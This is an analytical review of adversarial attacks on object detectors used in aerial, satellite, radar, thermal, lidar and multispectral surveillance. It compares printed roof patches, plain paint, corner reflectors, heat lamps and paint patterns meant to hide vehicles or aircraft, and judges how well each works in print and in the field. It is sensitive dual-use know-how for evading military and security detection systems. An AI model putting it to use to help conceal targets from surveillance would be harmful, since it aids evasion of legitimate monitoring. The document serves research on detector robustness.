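Shrestha and colleagues' simulated results fit this calculation. In nearly vertical views, a segmentation model missed 69% of vehicles from 19–30 metres up, but only 3.6% from 50–63 metres. These figures are rough because each comes from fewer than 70 images and the test used only three vehicle models. The results also suggest that a sharper sensor has a drawback for the observer, because it records both the pattern and the truck in more detail.

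### Where the pattern goes

A vehicle's roof is the obvious place for a pattern meant for an overhead sensor, and the pattern moves with the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues examined which parts of the image contributed to a segmentation model's "vehicle" label. The roof decal mostly weakened the evidence for a vehicle in the area it covered, and didn't draw the model's attention to itself. This may be why it had little effect on the box truck, where it covered only about 18% of the roof.

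Patterns beside a vehicle can work because detectors also use an object's surroundings. Woo and Lee placed strips 3.2 metres long and 0.2 metres wide along two or three sides of a car. In image files, the three-sided layout was the most effective they tested, reducing objectness by up to 85.5%, but the roof pattern worked better when printed. The strips also have practical drawbacks, because they stay behind when the car drives away and are less than four pixels wide at 0.056 metres per pixel and less than one pixel wide at 0.3 metres per pixel.

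Full-surface camouflage covers the whole vehicle with a pattern, so part of the pattern is visible from every side. To compute it, the attacker needs a 3D model of the vehicle and a program that renders it from different directions. Lou and colleagues also simulate how the paint reflects different lighting. They target detectors for self-driving cars, whose cameras may view a vehicle from any side. A satellite image taken from almost straight above mainly shows the roof and bonnet, so covering the doors would add little.

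All of these designs can look odd to a human analyst, so some researchers restrict the pattern to natural-looking textures. Shrestha and colleagues cite one aerial pattern made to resemble rust, and others that borrow a natural texture or come from an image generator. A rusty patch may attract less suspicion than a garish square, but the restriction leaves the attacker fewer designs to choose from.

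### Arrangements without a computed pattern

An unusual pose can fool a detector. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rendered 3D models of familiar objects, such as buses, in many orientations. Classifiers that easily recognised the objects in their usual poses were wrong for 97% of possible poses. Of the poses that fooled one classifier, 75.5% also fooled the YOLOv3 detector. Those percentages don't apply to a depot, because a parked truck never takes most of these poses. But a truck can lie on its side, and that pose is rare in training images.

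Shadows can also make a model misread traffic signs. Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, searched for shadow shapes that would do this and found them for about 98% of the signs in one set of images and 90% in another. The shadows are ordinary, but finding the right shape takes a computer. A shadow cast by the sun also moves during the day, so the chosen shape lasts only a short time.

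Plain paint can also make a model miss vehicles, though less often than a computed pattern does. Shrestha and colleagues' segmentation model missed 8.2% of vehicles with a grey two-metre square on the roof, 12.7% with a printable computed decal, and 26.5% with a decal computed without printing limits. An ordinary cargo design of the same size caused almost no misses, so covering part of the roof doesn't by itself explain the grey square's effect. The next section discusses striped trucks seen in Ukraine, which raise the question of whether paint has a similar effect in the field.

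The computed content mattered even less for detectors. The decals made the four detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles, but an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for about a third to nine tenths of those misses, depending on the detector. Without such a comparison, an attack rate may mostly measure the effect of putting something on the roof.

Ordinary objects can also mislead a detector by changing the context. A detector trained mostly on trucks in the open may do worse when a truck is parked close between shipping containers of the same shape and colour. Adding an object to hide a vehicle can also backfire. The segmentation model often missed much of the box truck's plain body. A grey square on the roof improved the match between the predicted and true outlines in 96% of images, apparently because anything on the roof made the blank box look more like a vehicle.

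### What each arrangement requires the attacker to know

Computing a pattern directly requires white-box access to the detector and a good estimate of the sensor's resolution and viewing angle. Even with white-box access, the pattern may have little effect. Shrestha and colleagues had this access to the RetinaNet detector, but its miss rate was less than two percentage points higher with their computed designs than with an ordinary decal.

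An attacker without access to the detector can compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the detector. Shrestha and colleagues' decal for printer colours added about 13 percentage points to the miss rate of the segmentation model it was designed for. It added between 2 and 18 points on four of the other five standard models, and 60 on the fifth. The smallest effect was on a model closely related to the original, so similarity between models is a poor guide to how well a pattern will transfer.

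An attacker who can query the real detector doesn't need a substitute. *ColorFD* searches for small squares of plain colour to put on aircraft. It first tries colours in different places to find where they lower the detector's confidence most, then repeatedly combines and varies the best arrangements. Zhong and colleagues' shadow search also needs only the model's outputs. But such searches can take many attempts, and someone hiding from a foreign satellite usually can't submit test images to the analysts' software.

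An attacker using unusual poses, plain paint or misleading surroundings only has to guess what the training images lacked. They can test the guess on a public detector, but can't tell whether it worked on the target detector without feedback from it. The tarpaulin requires no knowledge of the model.

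## Does it work outside the computer?

Most of the results so far come from images to which the pattern was added digitally. To use a pattern at the depot, somebody has to print it, fix it to a truck and leave it there until a sensor passes over. The printer changes the colours, the sheet creases or shines in the sun, and the camera blurs the details. The resulting loss of effect is called the digital-to-physical gap.

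Few groups have tried to measure this gap for overhead images. *CBA* (2023), which places patterns in the background around a target, called physical attacks on aerial detectors "somewhat scarce". Three years later, *ColorFD* said researchers still mostly evaluated physical attacks in image files. Three trials with printed patterns give enough detail to compare, and at first sight their results disagree.

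### Cars seen from a balcony and a drone

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported one of the first trials with real cars in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They retrained the YOLOv3 detector on overhead images of cars and had white-box access to it. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. For each place, they computed a pattern using several hundred photographs of it, printed the pattern on a sheet of coated paper about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and laid it on the roofs of cars they controlled.

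They measured the effect as a ratio:

average objectness with the pattern / average objectness without it

A ratio of 1 means the pattern had no effect. On the side street, the roof patterns gave ratios between 0.20 and 0.34. The car park results varied more, with 0.21 for a blue car, 0.51 for a grey one and 0.75 for a white one. The blue car had scored lower than the others even without a pattern, so it may have been an easier target.

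These ratios aren't miss rates. The unpatched cars that Du and colleagues show scored above 0.9. With a starting score of 0.9, a ratio of 0.20 gives 0.18, well below a detection threshold of 0.5. A ratio of 0.75 gives 0.67, so a detector with that threshold would usually still find the white car. The ratios are also averages, so scores in individual frames can fall on either side of the threshold.

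The patterns transferred to real cars, but the conditions favoured the attacker because Du and colleagues knew the detector, the height of the camera and what the street looked like. Someone hiding a truck from a satellite can photograph the depot freely but can't use the satellite's camera to do it.

### The best place for the pattern

Du and colleagues also laid three printed strips on the ground around a car. In image files, the strips reduced objectness by 81% on average and the roof pattern by 71%. On the real street, the roof pattern worked better. For the grey car in the sun, the strips left a ratio of 0.43 and the roof pattern 0.25. For the white car, the figures were 0.75 and 0.29.

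Woo and Lee report the same reversal, with reductions of 85.51% for the strips and 72.59% for the roof pattern in image files. Only these digital results are new, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the reversal. Their physical scores are identical to those of Du and colleagues to three decimal places, the numbers of video frames add up to the same totals, and the caption of their results table cites the earlier paper. The claim that roof patterns work better than strips in the real world therefore rests on tests of two cars on one street in sunshine.

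Even the digital ranking depends on the measure. Woo and Lee also report a mean average precision (mAP) of 56.2% on images without patterns. It fell to 6.0% with the roof pattern and 7.5% with the strips, so by this measure the roof pattern was already slightly more effective in image files. The two measures can disagree because a drop in objectness from 0.4 to 0.1 counts as a large reduction even if the operator's threshold is 0.5 and the detector would have missed the car without the pattern.

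The choice of measure affects another of their findings. Both teams tried adding simulated rain, fog and snow while computing the pattern, and both concluded that this didn't help. For Woo and Lee's roof pattern, it weakened the effect as measured by objectness but strengthened it as measured by mAP, which was 4.1% with the simulated weather and 6.0% without.

Woo and Lee suggest that strips lose their effect outdoors because it depends on their position relative to the car. A slightly different camera angle or a badly placed strip changes that position, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by shifting printed strips by known distances.

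### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, tried much more varied conditions in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to know whether such attacks matter to the US military. They drove a Jeep Wrangler through dense foliage and high desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). They fixed printed patterns to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

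The team used three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, and had white-box access to all of them. When they pasted the patterns into images, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. The printed patterns had much less effect. They interfered with the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that height, the camera could no longer clearly distinguish the pattern.

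Even at low height, interference didn't always make the Jeep disappear. In the examples Zhang and colleagues show from 100 feet, the detectors reported the Jeep as two separate objects. Under the usual overlap rule, that could count as a miss in a results table, although an analyst would see two boxes on a Jeep.

The detectors weren't well suited to the task. None had a class for Jeeps, two had not been designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. Without the printed patterns, all three still located the Jeep in most frames. Detectors would presumably be easier to fool in settings they weren't designed for, so the patterns' failure is more surprising.

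*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), by five of the same researchers, also concludes that such attacks are harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested. Because the two papers share so many authors and their tests are so similar, they probably amount to one body of evidence.

### Toy cars and a statistical bound

Shrestha and colleagues wanted to check their simulated roof decals without hiring a drone. They used die-cast model vehicles, relying on a simple fact about photographs. An object of length L at distance d covers

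fL/d pixels,

where f is the focal length of the camera measured in pixels. If the vehicle and the distance both shrink by the same factor, the picture keeps the same scale. They printed small decals, put them on two models and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair with and without the decal. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height fell within the range they had simulated.

The detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs with the decal. Zero successes in 21 trials doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero, so they calculated the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

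1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time. The probability would fall below 5% only if the true rate were above 13.3%. The test found no transfer, but the results don't show that the printed decal was any worse than the simulated one.

The bound may be too tight because it treats the 21 pairs as independent, though they came from only seven camera poses. If photographs from the same pose always gave the same outcome, there would be only seven independent trials, and the same formula would give a bound of about 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that it would take about a hundred pairs to distinguish their simulated rate from zero.

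They could evaluate the decal only on the detector, because the segmentation model they tried on the photographs outlined only 5 of the 24 toy vehicles properly even without a decal. In simulation, the decal had a larger effect on some segmentation models than on any detector. The computed design had added very little to this detector's miss rate in simulation, so there was little effect to lose in printing.

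The only success, a drop in score from 0.57 to 0.36, came from a pair that was excluded because the camera was closer than in any simulated view. One success is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that patterns work better at close range.

Only the RAND trial shows a pattern that worked almost perfectly in image files but failed at most heights in print. Woo and Lee's printed results come from Du and colleagues, who found a weaker but substantial effect. Shrestha and colleagues therefore overstate the agreement when they describe their result as pointing in the same direction as the RAND trial and Woo and Lee.

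### Why the results differ

The three trials compare as follows.

| Target | Height | Measure | Result in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three real cars | 40 m and 60 m | Objectness ratio | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| Jeep | Up to 122 m | Whether the detector located it correctly | Effect only below about 30 m |
| Two model vehicles | Equivalent of 21–49 m | Misses at a threshold of 0.5 | 0 of 21 |

Differences in access to the model can't explain this, because all three teams computed their patterns with white-box access to a detector. Zhang and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters, but only with small photographs in image files. Their classifier was right 73% of the time on unaltered images. An attacker with full knowledge reduced that to 8%, and one who knew neither the training data nor the model's design still reduced it to 18%. Nobody knows whether printed patterns seen from above would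 also work nearly as well without that knowledge.

Knowing the view in advance probably mattered more. Du and colleagues prepared each pattern for one place and one height, while the RAND patterns had to work over changing terrain and from any height up to 122 metres. The previous section showed that a pattern weakens as it has to cover more views, so the gap between these trials may come partly from the range of views and not only from printing.

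#### Height and pattern size

The trial with real cars found an effect at 60 metres and the one with the Jeep found none above 30, but the results can't be compared on height alone. The effect depends on how much ground each pixel covers, which varies with the lens and resolution as well as the height. A lens that magnifies twice as much records the same detail from twice as high. The RAND figure of 100 feet therefore applies only to one camera and one set of patterns.

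Counting pixels gives a fairer comparison. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated camera, f is 711 pixels, so at a height of h metres each pixel covers h/711 metres of ground. A decal two metres wide is 47 pixels across from a height of 30 metres and 28 from 50 metres. As the previous section described, most of the decal's simulated effect disappeared between those two heights, as its width in the image fell from 47 pixels to 28.

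Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pattern would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances. If the camera stayed the same, that would follow. A pattern one metre wide that works at 100 feet would need to be 250 metres wide at 25,000 feet. But surveillance aircraft and satellites carry much longer lenses than a hobby drone. If the pattern needs 47 pixels and each satellite pixel covers 0.3 metres, the required width is

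47 × 0.3 = 14 metres.

The 14-metre figure is rough because it comes from one model in a simulation. A detector trained on satellite images has to recognise vehicles from far fewer pixels, so a smaller pattern might also affect it. But 14 metres is much less than a football field and far more than a truck roof, so RAND's practical conclusion holds for vehicles, though a large aircraft or a warehouse has room for such a pattern.

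#### The measure of success

Whether a pattern succeeded can depend on the measure. In the car park, the pattern on the white car lowered the objectness score by about a quarter, but it would mostly have failed if success meant making the detector miss the car at a threshold of 0.5.

This makes the highest published figure hard to interpret. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) covers an entire vehicle with a pattern meant to fool drones' detectors. It computes the pattern using views from many distances and simulated scattering of light in the air, which should reduce the loss of effect at height. It reports a "temporal attack success rate" of 84.5%, apparently one of several new measures it proposes. The study included digital and physical tests, but its summary doesn't tie the 84.5% to either, or to a height or vehicle size, so the figure can't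 be read as the share of real vehicles hidden from a drone. The summary also reports that, compared with earlier methods, average precision fell by a mean of 18.4% across several detectors whose internals the attacker couldn't access.

#### A plain sheet of the same size

The simulations in the previous section showed that an ordinary decal can account for much of a computed decal's effect. To separate the two, a trial needs a size-matched control, meaning a plain or ordinary object of the same size in the same place. Shrestha and colleagues subtract one miss rate from the other:

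net effect = miss rate with the computed pattern − miss rate with the control

The control matters even where the computed decal seems strong. In the simulation, a model that finds objects from a written description missed 43% of vehicles with the computed decal when asked to find "a car", but it also missed 33% with an ordinary cargo design.

All three printed trials compared the patterned vehicle with the same vehicle left bare. Du and colleagues tested sheets of random colours only in image files, where the random sheet reduced objectness by 51% in the car park, compared with 88% for the computed pattern. Woo and Lee's digital results show a smaller benefit from computing the pattern when measured by mAP. A random sheet on the roof lowered mAP from 56% to 20%, and the computed pattern lowered it to 6%, so the random sheet produced about 70% of the total fall. Woo and Lee nevertheless conclude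 that the computed patterns mainly caused the drop. This is true for objectness, where the random sheet accounted for only 40% of the reduction.

The outdoor trials would be easy to repeat with a plain sheet. If such a sheet works nearly as well, the owner of the depot needs neither a computer nor access to the detector. The observer would also have a simpler remedy, because adding images of vehicles with ordinary clutter on their roofs to the training data would probably remove much of the effect.

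#### Aircraft

Aircraft have more room for a pattern than cars, and several groups have chosen them as targets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) computes patterns to hide aircraft, and *ColorFD* reports that its plain coloured squares also worked under real imaging conditions. The squares contain no fine detail for the printer or camera to lose. If they also work in further trials at realistic distances, part of the gap between digital and physical results may be due to a weakness of intricate designs.

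### A detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an almost perfect pattern couldn't hide a moving vehicle from video. With a success rate of 99%, they calculate, the detector would still recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, and a clever program could build a track from that. The figure matches video at 30 frames a second. The detector finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, so the average gap between detections is

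1/0.01 = 100 frames, and 100/30 = 3.3 seconds.

If each frame were an independent trial, the vehicle would have almost no chance of staying hidden. The probability of staying undetected for t seconds would be 0.99^(30t), which is about 5% for ten seconds and one in 70 million for a minute.

But consecutive frames are taken a thirtieth of a second apart, from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. The average number of detections stays the same, but they come in bunches. If the detector keeps finding the vehicle for a full second each time it finds it, a success rate of 99% means the vehicle is detected for one second in every 100 on average, and the program has to recognise it again after a gap of more than a minute and a half. In the extreme case, the pattern hides the vehicle on 99 drives and fails throughout the hundredth.

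The printed trials suggest that bunching occurs. In Shrestha and colleagues' photographs, the detector's confidence barely changed in six of the seven poses and fell by 0.15 in the seventh. In the car park, the pattern worked well on the blue car and poorly on the white one. Success seems to depend on the vehicle and the view, which change slowly or not at all from one frame to the next.

This weakens the 3.3-second figure but not the whole argument. If success depends on the view, a drone can find a view that defeats the pattern and stay there. Zhang and colleagues point out that the person hiding the vehicle can't control the angle or scale of the picture. A success rate of 99% is also generous. Shrestha and colleagues' decal reached 69% in simulation at its best heights, and at that rate a detector would still find the vehicle in about nine frames every second.

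The argument doesn't apply to still images. A satellite that photographs the depot once a day takes far fewer frames than a video camera recording 30 a second. If each day's result were independent, a pattern that hid the truck in 99% of photographs would first fail after 100 days on average. Video is hard to hide from mostly because it gives the observer so many chances to detect the truck.

### Tyres, silhouettes and stripes

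Armed forces have gone ahead without better trials. Photographs taken since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine show several simple arrangements that might fool image software. For each one, it helps to separate what the photographs show, what experts think the arrangement was for, and what anyone has measured.

In 2023, commercial satellite images showed car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Their purpose is less certain. A NATO official told CNN at the time that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a different explanation, saying that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her position gives her claim some weight, but there is no published error rate to support it. Both explanations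 could be true, since a tyre can interfere with both a small explosive and a classifier.

This is at least physically possible. A car tyre is about 0.6 or 0.7 metres across, or roughly two pixels in a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels, so the sensor can record it, unlike the fine detail of many printed patterns. A strategic bomber is tens of metres long and often stays parked for days, which makes it the kind of large, stationary target for which Zhang and colleagues consider patterns feasible.

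Satellite images have also shown outlines of aircraft painted on the ground at Russian air bases, and of ships on quays. These attempted decoys needn't involve software, and British defence intelligence suggested that the painted ships were probably meant to confuse human drone operators. A flat outline casts no shadow, so a careful analyst with images from different times of day should be able to recognise it. A detector that processes one image at a time and has learned mainly from outlines could do worse, but this is only a prediction.

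In 2026, trucks with striped paint appeared in Ukraine. The stripes could break up a truck's outline for a drone pilot, disturb a detector, or help troops recognise their own vehicles, and it is impossible to tell from a photograph which purpose was intended. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks in October 2026 describes the effect of such measures on classifiers as a proposal. Its author sells decoys, so they have practical experience but also a commercial interest in the idea.

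The closest measurement is the simulated grey roof square from the previous section. It suggests that paint without a computed pattern can have some effect, but the effect depends heavily on the design, and that study did not include stripes.

Soldiers' use of a method is weak evidence that it works. Tyres and paint cost almost nothing compared with a bomber, so trying them makes sense even if the chance of success is small. Outsiders could learn more by running a public detector on archived satellite images of the same aircraft with and without tyres, at the same resolution and similar sun angles, and comparing the miss rates. The result would apply only to that detector.

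### Is the danger overstated?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An attacker needs to know a lot about the detector, can't choose the viewing angle, and usually has cheaper ways to hide something. Once the observer notices a particular pattern, it is often trivial to retrain the detector to resist it. For further protection, they recommend combining sensors and image scales, which a later section covers.

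The trial by Du and colleagues is too narrow to support their claim that the threat to software that processes satellite images is "palpable". They filmed cars from 40 and 60 metres, and studied weather only by adding it to image files. In a satellite image taken from hundreds of kilometres away, with 0.3-metre pixels, their roof sheet would cover about four by three pixels.

But the RAND team studied only hiding and left decoys for future work, so its conclusion doesn't cover them. A decoy doesn't have to remove a strong signal from a real vehicle. It can also be as large as the ground allows, so the lack of room on a roof matters less.

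A quick repair also requires somebody to notice the attack. In the scenario constructed by Zhang and colleagues, people review only the objects that the software reports, so they never see a truck that it misses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the time needed to discover an attack varies widely, depending on luck and how often people make spot checks. An observer who can't visit the depot may go on trusting a detector for months after a single roof pattern has defeated it.

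An effect that disappears above 100 feet is of little use against a satellite, but it could matter a great deal against a small attack drone, which has to fly low to reach its target and may rely on a simple detector for the last part of the flight. RAND argues that the drone's video gives it many chances to detect the target despite the pattern, but the drone has only a few seconds to do so.

Judging by the published trials, a printed roof pattern is a poor way to hide a truck from a satellite. It is more likely to work against a low-flying drone, and it is largely untested on large parked aircraft. The depot owner would still do better with the tarpaulin, which works at any distance and against any detector that relies on seeing the truck.

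## What changes with radar, thermal, laser and multispectral sensors?

An ordinary plastic tarpaulin hides a truck from a camera, but it lets most radar waves through, and a warm engine may heat it enough to show up on a thermal camera. Someone who wants to mislead these sensors has to change the radar echo, the surface's heat, the measured distance, or the light the surface reflects at wavelengths people can't see. Patterns printed to fool ordinary cameras mostly don't change these.

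### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses toward the ground, and the brightness of each pixel shows how much energy came back from that patch of ground. Calm water reflects the pulses away from the radar and looks dark. Vehicles and buildings usually look bright because they have smooth, reflective surfaces that meet at right angles. A piece of metal with the right shape can change a SAR image substantially, while ordinary paint has almost no effect.

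The simplest such shape is a corner reflector, which consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A pulse that bounces off all three plates goes back the way it came. Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section σ, the area of an idealised target that would return the same energy. For square plates of side a and a radar wavelength λ, the maximum is

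σ = 12πa⁴/λ²

A reflector with plates 0.3 metres wide has a radar cross-section of about 310 square metres at a wavelength of 3.125 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues give 500 square metres for a reflector one foot wide at a shorter wavelength. Doubling the width of the plates makes the echo 16 times as strong. But a reflector works well over only about a quarter of a full turn, so at least four are needed to cover every direction.

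The RAND team simulated what such reflectors do to a detector. They trained the detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, already pasted into larger radar scenes. They then calculated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the images. A detection counted as correct only if the detector got both the bounding box and the vehicle type right.

| Test | Mean average precision |
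|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on vehicles, after retraining the detector | 56% |

Bright spots elsewhere in the scene didn't interfere with the detector. In a few images, the team also tried every placement of three reflectors, which worked best close together near one vehicle. It's unclear from the fall to 32% whether the detector missed the vehicles or found them and got the type wrong. The difference matters to the owner because a tank that the software reports as the wrong type of tank may still attract an inspection.

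Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide something, because the observer can retrain the detector. Simple software can also find bright spots in a radar image without machine learning, and because these suggest a man-made object, the observer may then send a camera to look. The retraining argument is weaker than the one about bright spots, because the retrained detector only had to handle a reflector at the centre of the vehicle, and an owner can put reflectors elsewhere.

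The position of the reflectors matters a great deal. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) searched for the reflector positions and angles that would best fool a classifier that names the vehicle in a cropped radar image. Earlier attacks depended on the attacker knowing which direction the radar would look from. SAIPAS averages over many directions, much as methods for designing printed patterns average over camera views. The reflectors were 0.3 metres wide, about the same as RAND's, and the vehicle images came from the same 1990s collection. The study measured the fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong once the reflectors are added.

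| Reflectors | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Three, optimised | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | 82.2% |
| Four, in random positions | 7.4% |

The outdoor trials of printed patterns had no control like the random arrangement, which shows that most of the effect comes from where the reflectors are and which way they face, not simply from adding bright spots. A detector that has learned to ignore a reflector in one position may therefore still be vulnerable to reflectors in others, though neither team tested this. The arrangement computed for one classifier also fooled another, AlexNet, in 76.9% of cases, but some other models were fooled less often.

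There are three reasons for some caution about the 69.1% figure. The original images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright a reflector would look next to a vehicle. All the images of a given vehicle type show the same scene from different directions, so the test doesn't show whether an arrangement computed at one site would work at another. The classifier also has to choose one of ten vehicle types and can't report that no vehicle is present, so fooling it makes it misidentify the vehicle but doesn't hide the vehicle.

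Other researchers have studied whether the arrangement could be built. Some earlier designs put bright points in a vehicle's radar shadow, where a reflector would receive no pulse to return. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) avoids this by allowing reflecting objects only on the target. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studies an attacker who has only synthetic radar images and wants to fool models that work on measured ones. Attacks that added three scatterers succeeded in 26.25% of cases on average across three models, or 35.25% with a method designed to improve transfer.

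All of these results, including RAND's, come from simulations. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack physically against a SAR system. An attacker could also transmit false echoes at the radar, which might fool people as well as software, but the resulting data would be fabricated, not authentic.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that every surface gives off. The amount depends on the surface's temperature and material, so heating, cooling or insulating something changes how it looks to the camera. *The Heat is On*, by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, describes earlier experiments in which people wore ice packs, warm patches or small bulbs to evade the person detectors of fixed surveillance cameras. This is ordinary scene arrangement, because the camera accurately records a body with cold or hot patches.

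Bhupathiraju and colleagues, who presented their study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, attacked the thermal camera's internal processing instead. They used a $20 ceramic heat lamp of the kind sold for reptile tanks, which emits infrared radiation that people can't see. With it, they exploited weaknesses in how thermal cameras adjust contrast, correct sensor errors and focus heat.

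The contrast problem arises because the sensor distinguishes 16,000 or more levels, while detectors usually work with images that have 256. Many cameras compress the range with a method that keeps detail at the most common temperatures. In scenes with very varied temperatures, however, this method can turn into simple linear scaling:

output = α × 255 × (I − Imin)/(Imax − Imin)

Here, I is a pixel's raw value, Imin and Imax are the lowest and highest values in the image, and α is a constant, about 0.83 for one of the cameras. Suppose the coldest point in a scene has a raw value of 6,000, a pedestrian 7,200 and the warmest point 7,600. The pedestrian's converted value is 159. If a lamp with a raw value of 14,000 appears anywhere in the image, that value drops to 32 and the pedestrian almost merges with the background, despite being as warm as before.

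The error correction, which continually estimates each pixel's drift and adjusts for it, has a different weakness. If a hot object stays in view, the correction treats some of its heat as drift and keeps subtracting it after the object has gone, leaving a dark shape in the image, sometimes for minutes. Heat can also reflect inside the lens and produce a ghost image on the opposite side of the picture. In an ordinary camera, such reflections take the shape of the lens opening, but thermal lenses preserve the shape of the source. A person-shaped source can therefore produce a ghost that a detector classifies as a pedestrian.

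The researchers tested the contrast and correction problems from a car moving at 40 kilometres an hour. With one camera, three detectors missed a pedestrian next to the lamp every time. With a second camera, they missed the pedestrian 93% to 100% of the time, and with a third, 43% to 78%. Ghost shapes left by the faulty correction made the detectors report a pedestrian who wasn't there at least 55% of the time with one camera and at least 91% with another. The ghosts also caused errors in models that combined the thermal image with an ordinary photograph, even though they appeared only in the thermal image.

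The perfect score is partly due to the set-up, because Bhupathiraju and colleagues adjusted that camera's contrast limit in their outdoor tests so that linear scaling would occur. At two limits within the usual range, they found that 19% and 32% of the images in a driving dataset would trigger linear scaling. They also showed that the weakness can be fixed by making the contrast method ignore sudden spikes in the raw values. With this change, one detector found a pedestrian next to the lamp in at least 96% of images.

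These attacks make it harder to say what counts as an "accurate reading". The lamp is a real object that emits the radiation the camera measures, so it isn't a false signal by the test in the second section. Yet after a faulty correction, the camera can show a dark figure on an empty road. In the earlier notation, y should match s(w) for the current scene, but it now also depends on where the lamp was a few minutes ago. The lens ghost makes the camera show heat where the scene has none. Both readings are inaccurate, even though the attacker only arranged the scene.

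The contrast problem is closer to software misinterpreting an accurate reading. Apart from rounding, the image still shows every surface in the correct order from cold to warm, but the pedestrian and the background differ too little in it for the detector to pick out the pedestrian.

As with the cotton in the Xi'an air monitors, the answer depends on what counts as the sensor. The heat-sensitive array behind the lens correctly measured the radiation that reached it in all three cases. But if the sensor is the whole camera, the dark shape and the ghost are sensor faults. This broader definition is more useful to a customer, who receives only the finished image.

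### Laser ranging

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A pulse that returns after t seconds hit a surface ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Repeating this in many directions produces a cloud of points that traces the surrounding surfaces. A coloured pattern has little effect on these distances, so attackers have to change the shapes in the scene.

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) computed the shape of an object to put on a car's roof. The measured distances to the object and the car remain correct, but the additional points cause the detector to overlook the whole car. They report a success rate of 80% for simulated objects added to recorded laser scans.

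Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a single object can mislead a camera and a lidar at once, although combining the two sensors should make an attack harder because both have to be misled. They computed a shape for an obstacle in the road that changes both the laser points and the object's appearance in the photograph, so that a self-driving car fails to detect it and drives into it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the perception software of open-source driving systems. They also 3D-printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and lidar, but the crashes took place only in a simulator.

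Some of the researchers behind the roof object then tested a similar object on detectors that combine camera and lidar data. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), they found that successful attacks worked mainly by corrupting the camera data. The object could also make the detector report nonexistent vehicles far away from it, because the software attached misleading image features to the wrong laser points. Adding a lidar therefore doesn't guarantee protection if the software lets corrupted camera data outweigh the lidar data.

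### Multispectral satellites

A multispectral camera measures reflected sunlight in several bands, including some that people can't see. Two paints that look alike may reflect very different amounts of near-infrared light, so someone can try to mislead the software in the invisible bands with paint that looks ordinary.

Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, applied this idea to software that decides which images a satellite keeps. The European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 mission carried a neural network that labelled each image cloudy or clear, and the satellite sent only the clear ones to the ground to save bandwidth. If a pattern on the ground makes a clear scene look cloudy to the network, analysts never receive the image.

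The team rebuilt the detector, which used three of the 13 bands in its training data, and measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light. They computed a pattern, made from mixtures of those paints, that would raise the detector's "cloudy" score. Some versions also had to blend in with hills or desert in visible light. All the test scenes were cloudless, and the detector labelled every one correctly before the team added a pattern.

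| Restrictions on the pattern | Scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% |
| Colours close to the 80 paints | 19% |
| The same, blending in with hills | 28% |
| The same, blending in with desert | 37% |

Each extra restriction weakened the pattern, but even the desert version made the satellite's software reject most clear scenes. The pattern covered two by two kilometres, less than 4% of an image about ten kilometres across, but analysts could still lose the whole image because the detector gives each image a single label. Splitting the same area into four squares was much less effective, and the detector then labelled 62% to 87% of scenes correctly, depending on how close together the squares were.

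Using all 13 bands was a much better defence than using a larger network. With 13 bands, the detector recognised 96% of the scenes as clear, even though Du and colleagues had computed a new pattern for it. Two three-band networks of twice the original size recognised only 38% and 25%. The extra bands probably help because the paint has to resemble cloud in every band at once.

The team tested the patterns only in archived images because they couldn't control a satellite or paint four square kilometres of ground. They note that some airports and solar farms are larger than that. But a single coat would take about 400,000 litres of paint if each litre covered ten square metres.

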